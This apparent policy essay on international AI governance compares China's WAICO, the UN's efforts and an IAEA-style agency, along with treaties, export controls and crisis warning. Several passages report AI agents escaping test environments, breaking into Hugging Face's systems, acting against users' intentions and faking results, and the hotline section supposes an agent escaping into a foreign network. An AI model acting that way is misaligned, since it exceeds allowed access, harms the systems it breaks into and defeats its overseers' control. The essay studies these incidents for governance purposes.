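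Klein and Patrick correctly predicted that China would promise to respect each country's sovereignty over its use of AI. A Chinese position paper of July 2026, quoted by ChinaTechNews, gives countries the right to "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, found the same emphasis when they compared 15 AI governance bodies and instruments just before the signing. They scored each one on its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue together scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2. The comparison is rough, because the researchers scored WAICO on its founding statement and several other bodies on negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. WAICO also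 has no test of shared values for new members.

The existence of an alternative supplier supports the objection to the nuclear model, but it does not show that Western conditions led countries to turn to China. Governments may have joined because joining required little of them and the training was useful, and they can often accept help from both sides. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals.

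In August 2026 the US State Department drafted a letter warning 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI that they could not also join China's framework, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026). The letter had not been sent when Diarra (2026) described it on 17 August in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*.

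Klein and Patrick discuss asking recipients to use AI safely and respect human rights, whereas under the letter's condition recipients would be asked to give up a rival supplier. This would be an attempt to recreate the lack of alternatives that Klein and Patrick think made the nuclear bargain work. But it could succeed only with countries that value the American coalition more than the Chinese one, and some countries have bargaining power of their own. Kazakhstan, for example, could be an important source of minerals that the American initiative needs.

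Open-weight models make conditions even harder to enforce, because the supplier cannot take the models back after releasing them. Conditions would have to apply instead to chips, cloud computing, money or continuing support. China Economic Review notes that Xi used WAICO's launch to promote Chinese open-weight models.

### Rival or supplement to the UN?

When Chinese officials proposed WAICO, they called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and said the UN should remain the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Supporting the UN is one of WAICO's three official priorities, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Guey and colleagues instead interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which states that dislike existing institutions build new ones to contest their rules. This goes further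 than forum shopping, in which states use institutions that already exist.

Both descriptions are partly right, because WAICO has several functions. Chinese training places add to whatever the UN provides, and a country loses little by accepting both. But WAICO's functions also include harmonising technical standards and making systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. If WAICO's members adopted standards that conflicted with those of existing international bodies, companies would have to choose between them or build for both. WAICO's first standards, if it issues any, will be better evidence of its role than its statements about the UN.

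The UN's own plans for funding have moved slowly. In September 2024 the High-Level Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI and a network to build skills. UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact that month, but they did not create the fund in it and instead asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Guterres was still calling for a fund, with a target of $3 billion.

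That target is thirty times the size of the British-led programme for Africa. But a voluntary fund needs large donors, and the two countries with the most AI to share have reasons to give through other channels. The United States has its own coalition and voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel. China can get more credit and more influence over how recipients use the money through an organisation based in Shanghai. The competition for goodwill that Klein and Patrick hoped would help poorer countries may therefore lead to more aid, but with little of it going through the UN.

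### Paying for data and sharing research

Klein and Patrick find two gaps in both models. The first concerns the data that poorer countries provide. AI companies need more varied data to make their systems work well for people outside rich countries. Klein and Patrick call collecting this data "inherently extractive", even if those people get better systems, because most of the profit goes to the companies' home countries.

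Klein and Patrick suggest borrowing from the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity that entered into force in 2014. A country that is party to the protocol can, for example, require a foreign company to get a permit and the country's informed consent before sampling a plant there. The company then owes the country a share of the benefits, which may be royalties, knowledge or technology. A similar agreement for AI would let governments regulate how foreign companies collect data in their countries and ask for something in return.

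The biodiversity convention treats natural resources as belonging to the state, but Klein and Patrick acknowledge that countries do not agree that data have the same legal status. Genetic resources have not been a simple case either, since Raustiala and Victor coined the term "regime complex" to describe how they are governed.

The idea also has practical difficulties. A company may have to visit a country to collect a plant, but it can copy a public web page from anywhere, and so can its competitors. A model learns from so many documents that it is hard to measure how much one country's data contributed. Payment might also go to a government even though the data came from its citizens, and an authoritarian government could use its power to grant permits to control what people share. The idea would work best for data that companies cannot copy from the web, such as hospital records or new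 recordings of a local language. A hospital or community could negotiate its own terms for such data without waiting for a treaty.

The second gap is joint research. Klein and Patrick mention CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries run together, and an international project to build a large fusion reactor. Like the World Climate Research Programme, their approach would emphasize cooperation between rich and poor countries more than those two projects do. Scientists from developing countries would help choose the problems and learn how to build systems, instead of receiving finished products. Klein and Patrick also think this could encourage agreement on safe, rights-based standards without strict conditions.

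Joint research is a promising way around the problem of the second supplier, because researchers who work together can adopt shared safety practices without anyone threatening to cut them off. But a joint laboratory would be unlikely to match the computing budgets of leading AI companies. It would do better to work on things those companies neglect, such as crop diseases or languages with little written text. WAICO also promises joint research, so Western countries would compete with China here too.

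### Benefits without a say

Klein and Patrick warn that progress in giving developing countries access to AI does not guarantee progress in giving them a part in governing it, or the reverse. A country could decide how to spend a grant from something like the Global Fund, or gain a right to technology by accepting a nuclear-style bargain, but neither would give it any influence over how a company in California trains its next model or decides whether to release it.

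Klein and Patrick hoped that the Global Digital Compact would give developing countries more influence. The compact led to the annual Global Dialogue, where every state can speak, but after the first meeting, commitments looked likely only on access to AI. Developing countries may therefore get offers of help from the forum before they get a role in setting rules for the companies that build AI.

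WAICO gives its members a formal role in an organisation that may write standards. But most members have limited technical capabilities, and SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. That will depend partly on whether WAICO trains officials to draft and challenge standards or only to use the systems China supplies.

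## Collective security and the comparison with the IAEA

A country cannot opt out of harm from an AI system built or misused abroad. Besides autonomous weapons, Klein and Patrick worry about three such dangers. AI could help states and terrorists make deadlier biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. A race for military advantage could lead major powers into war through miscalculation. And a very capable system might pursue aims that its creators did not intend. The most common proposal for an international response to these dangers is to copy the IAEA.

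### What OpenAI proposed

The best-known proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. It concerns future systems "dramatically more capable than even" artificial general intelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also limit how widely a company deployed a system and set its level of security.

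The agency would focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit. Altman and his co-authors thought the systems of 2023 were about as risky as other internet technologies and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. The proposal would therefore not have covered OpenAI's own products at the time.

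The post proposes starting with voluntary measures rather than a treaty. Companies would first adopt some of the agency's likely requirements, and individual countries could then impose them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help find the relevant projects. The post gives no figure for the threshold and specifies no penalty for a country that refuses inspection.

### How nuclear inspections work

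A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about the plants that handle it. Operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing items and taking samples, and they use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the agency cannot confirm that all the material is accounted for, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

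Inspectors who check only declared material can miss a secret programme, as they did in Iraq before 1991. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more sites. Klein and Patrick consider the IAEA's record impressive, despite its failure in North Korea.

Klein and Patrick get the IAEA's history slightly wrong. They write that the agency, established in 1957, was designed to ensure compliance with the NPT, but governments did not conclude that treaty until 1968. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) correctly write in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a UN conference approved the agency's statute in 1956 and that the NPT later expanded the agency's mandate. Until then, its safeguards covered only particular reactors and supplies.

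Governments can create an inspection agency before they agree on who must give up what, but the IAEA still relied on treaties. Its statute was a treaty, and its inspectors gained the right to check all of a country's declared material only through agreements under the NPT.

### Is AI too different?

Klein and Patrick object first that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires scarce material, advanced manufacturing and a programme so large that even a government struggles to hide it. AI is a broad set of technologies that spread easily, "except for the most advanced chips". That exception matters because OpenAI's proposal covers only the most capable systems, which developers train on huge numbers of these chips. Companies in just five places, including the United States and China, dominate production of specialised AI chips, so inspectors would have a fairly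 short supply chain to trace.

The comparison fails when inspectors must judge whether a model is dangerous. Inspectors who have accounted for a country's plutonium know that nobody has made a bomb from it, but accounting for the chips in a data centre may only tell them how much computing went into a model. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science, in which changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter the result. Britain's AI institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Anyone can also copy a trained model once a company releases it, whereas plutonium cannot be copied.

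Another difference is that private companies lead the development of AI and have little financial reason to slow down. Klein and Patrick conclude that any similar regime would have to spell out the companies' legal responsibilities. That is true, but private companies run nuclear plants too. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which then require operators to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. The same arrangement could work for AI if the American and Chinese governments were willing to impose it.

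Klein and Patrick also contrast the concrete threat of nuclear weapons with an extinction risk from AI that was still theoretical in 2024. Experts still disagree about extinction, but there is now more evidence that developers can lose control of their systems on a small scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These incidents weaken the argument that an inspector would have only hypothetical failures to look for, though they are not evidence that AI will cause extinction.

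Klein and Patrick's remaining objection is that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted restraint because each could destroy the other, while nothing comparable would push the United States and China to agree on AI. The dates weaken this as an argument about founding an agency, since both superpowers joined the IAEA in 1957, five years before the Cuban Missile Crisis, while they were still building up their arsenals.

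The superpowers could accept the IAEA partly because it would mostly inspect other countries. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, since most of the leading developers are there. Rivalry is therefore a serious obstacle, though for a somewhat different reason than Klein and Patrick give.

### What a treaty would require

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements published since 2023 and present Klein and Patrick's regime complex as an alternative for people who think treaties are not feasible soon. Most of the treaty proposals set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times the lowest figure. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train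 GPT-3 in 2020, so the lowest threshold would cover many models that now look primitive.

Any fixed threshold would soon become outdated because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers suggest every couple of months. Governments could not ratify a new treaty that often, so they would have to authorize an institution to change it. The EU's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, already gives that authority to the European Commission's AI Office.

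Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a still higher one, above which nobody could. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a less centralised system. Above the threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers' models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

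Advocates also disagree about the form of the agreement. Some would start with a treaty between two states, because it may be easier to conclude. Others favour a framework convention, in which governments accept general obligations first and negotiate detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. Trager and colleagues think an organisation could certify countries that enforce international standards, and that certified countries could restrict trade in AI products with the rest. They note that such agreements need not be treaties. Klein and Patrick cite the same work when they suggest rating countries on AI, so the two camps are closer than they seem when they argue over treaties.

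### Codes of conduct and hotlines

Klein and Patrick suggest that governments begin with codes of conduct for AI in fields such as nuclear weapons and cyberspace. Their precedents are not very encouraging. Several countries supported a code for outer space because reopening the 1967 Outer Space Treaty would have been hard, but the negotiations failed in 2015. The 2008 Ilulissat Declaration on the Arctic succeeded, but its signatories mainly reaffirmed the law of the sea, which already settled many of the relevant questions. Advanced AI has no comparable body of law. Military use is a partial exception, because humanitarian law already applies to weapons. Klein and Patrick think governments are more likely to agree on how it applies to autonomous weapons than to ban them.

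Klein and Patrick also recommend confidence-building measures, which are also voluntary. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, observed each other's military exercises, and exchanged information about forces and budgets. AI equivalents might include shared testing standards, information about deployed systems, and statements of how autonomously those systems will act.

Such statements would be hard to check. An observer at an exercise can count tanks but cannot see how much freedom a drone's software has, and an update could change that overnight. A hotline seems more useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network, the US government would want to tell Beijing quickly that this was not an attack, though it would first have to learn of the escape from the company.

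### Controlling exports

Export control clubs have more force because their members can withhold exports. Klein and Patrick discuss four, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate exports of conventional arms and of technology with civilian and military uses. A club for AI could reserve advanced chips for buyers who met international standards. The United States restricted China's access to such chips in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and reached agreements with Japan and the Netherlands to extend the controls.

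Klein and Patrick see a dilemma in this approach. Western governments want to hold China back and also to encourage it to act responsibly, but a country that gets nothing from a system of controls has good reason to undermine it. The nuclear bargain offered technology in return for inspection. A chip club could offer a similar bargain by selling chips to any country that let inspectors into its data centres, but the United States would then have to stop using the controls to stay ahead of China.

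In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public, which is consistent with Klein and Patrick's expectation that models and algorithms would be harder to control than chips.

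China's commerce ministry lists preventing misuse as one of its aims. If Washington shares that aim, the two governments could coordinate some of their controls, as nuclear suppliers did. They could also use the controls against each other in a trade dispute, which seems more likely at present.

### Warning of a crisis

Klein and Patrick use the Financial Stability Board as one model for early warning and crisis response. The G20 created the board in April 2009, during the financial crisis. It develops standards for large international financial institutions and works with the International Monetary Fund on exercises to look for signs of instability. Another model is disease surveillance. The World Health Organization opened an intelligence hub for epidemics in 2021 and maintains a network of more than 250 institutions that help respond to outbreaks.

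For existential risk, Klein and Patrick suggest a more unusual model, the tracking of asteroids and comets. Astronomers have found about 95% of the estimated 1,000 near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, and none of these is on course to hit the planet. They have found only 42% of the estimated 25,000 objects wider than 140 metres, any of which could destroy a city. The comparison shows why governments might pay to watch for a danger that is unlikely in any given year.

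Warning systems for financial crises, disease outbreaks and asteroids have sources of information that a system for AI would lack. Financial regulators can order banks to open their books. Doctors can notice patients in an outbreak even if a government would prefer to keep it quiet. Astronomers can look for asteroids without anyone's permission, and asteroids follow predictable orbits. But a dangerous capability in an AI model may appear inside a company months before outsiders can test for it. When Klein and Patrick wrote, the OECD was tracking AI incidents and still working on a way for people to report them directly. An effective warning system for AI would probably have to require companies to report, and someone would have to enforce the requirement.

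### Who could act on the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Officials said in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI had told the European Commission before going public, and that Anthropic had done the same about separate breaches during its own tests. The White House was monitoring the OpenAI case by 23 July, according to Revell's (2026) *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*.

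Outside assessment followed fairly quickly. OpenAI and two independent research groups published technical reports on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The UN's scientific panel released its brief less than a month later. But neither the researchers nor the panel could force a company to hand over evidence. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. For now, such investigations depend on companies agreeing to them.

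Of the international institutions that dealt with the breach, only the EU's AI Office can compel companies to act, and it gained that power on 2 August, after the breach. It can demand information, evaluate a model directly and require access to it, including source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also require a company to correct violations or serious systemic risks. Companies that refuse access face fines. Only about 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

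The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies as a step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

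The extent of the office's powers is unclear. Constantin reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts testing out of the office's reach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that companies had to report a breach like this one but may not have to report future incidents. In one disputed case, OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

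Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would not cover a breach like this, which happened during a test. The agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would do better because it could inspect systems and set security levels as well as limit deployment. An inspector might still have overlooked the weakness that the agents exploited, but the agency could have demanded evidence afterwards without waiting for OpenAI to offer it.

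Several organisations examined the incident from different angles within about three months, which gives some support to Klein and Patrick's argument for dividing the labour. They could do so largely because OpenAI disclosed the incident. A regime complex that depends on voluntary disclosure will work less well when a company has more to hide.

### A new institution within the complex?

The breaches became part of the case for a new international body in September. As of the 21st, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, and remained open to more. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution"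 that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds.

The leaders' call is more cautious than OpenAI's proposal. Both use a capability threshold, but crossing the leaders' threshold would lead to a meeting of governments, whereas OpenAI's agency could restrict deployment. The call doesn't specify who would carry out the verification, so the verifier could be anything from a small secretariat that compares national test results to an inspectorate like the IAEA.

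None of the five places that dominate chip production was on the list that day. The Netherlands was on it, and has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The UN Security Council held a briefing on AI on 23 September, but Aguirre reported that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that month. The United States and China can each veto enforcement action in the Security Council, so an AI agency that reported violations there, as the IAEA does, could do little against either country.

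A new institution could join the regime complex rather than replace it. The IAEA works alongside the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Security Council and separate arms control agreements, and it has no authority over any of them. An AI agency could likewise specialise in verifying what developers do with the most capable models, while the UN panel assessed the science and other bodies dealt with standards and aid. The leaders seem to intend something like this, since they want to build on existing mechanisms. Klein and Patrick's objections to an IAEA for AI therefore apply to one possible part of a complex, and someone could reject them while accepting the rest of the paper.

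But such an agency would gain little from the selective membership that makes a regime complex attractive. Although a club of states can write standards without its rivals, it cannot verify what happens in data centres in countries that refuse to admit inspectors. Supporters of the call can still begin with the voluntary and national steps that OpenAI described in 2023. Six governments joined the Paris declaration in November, which promises published evaluations, and five of them had been on the September list.
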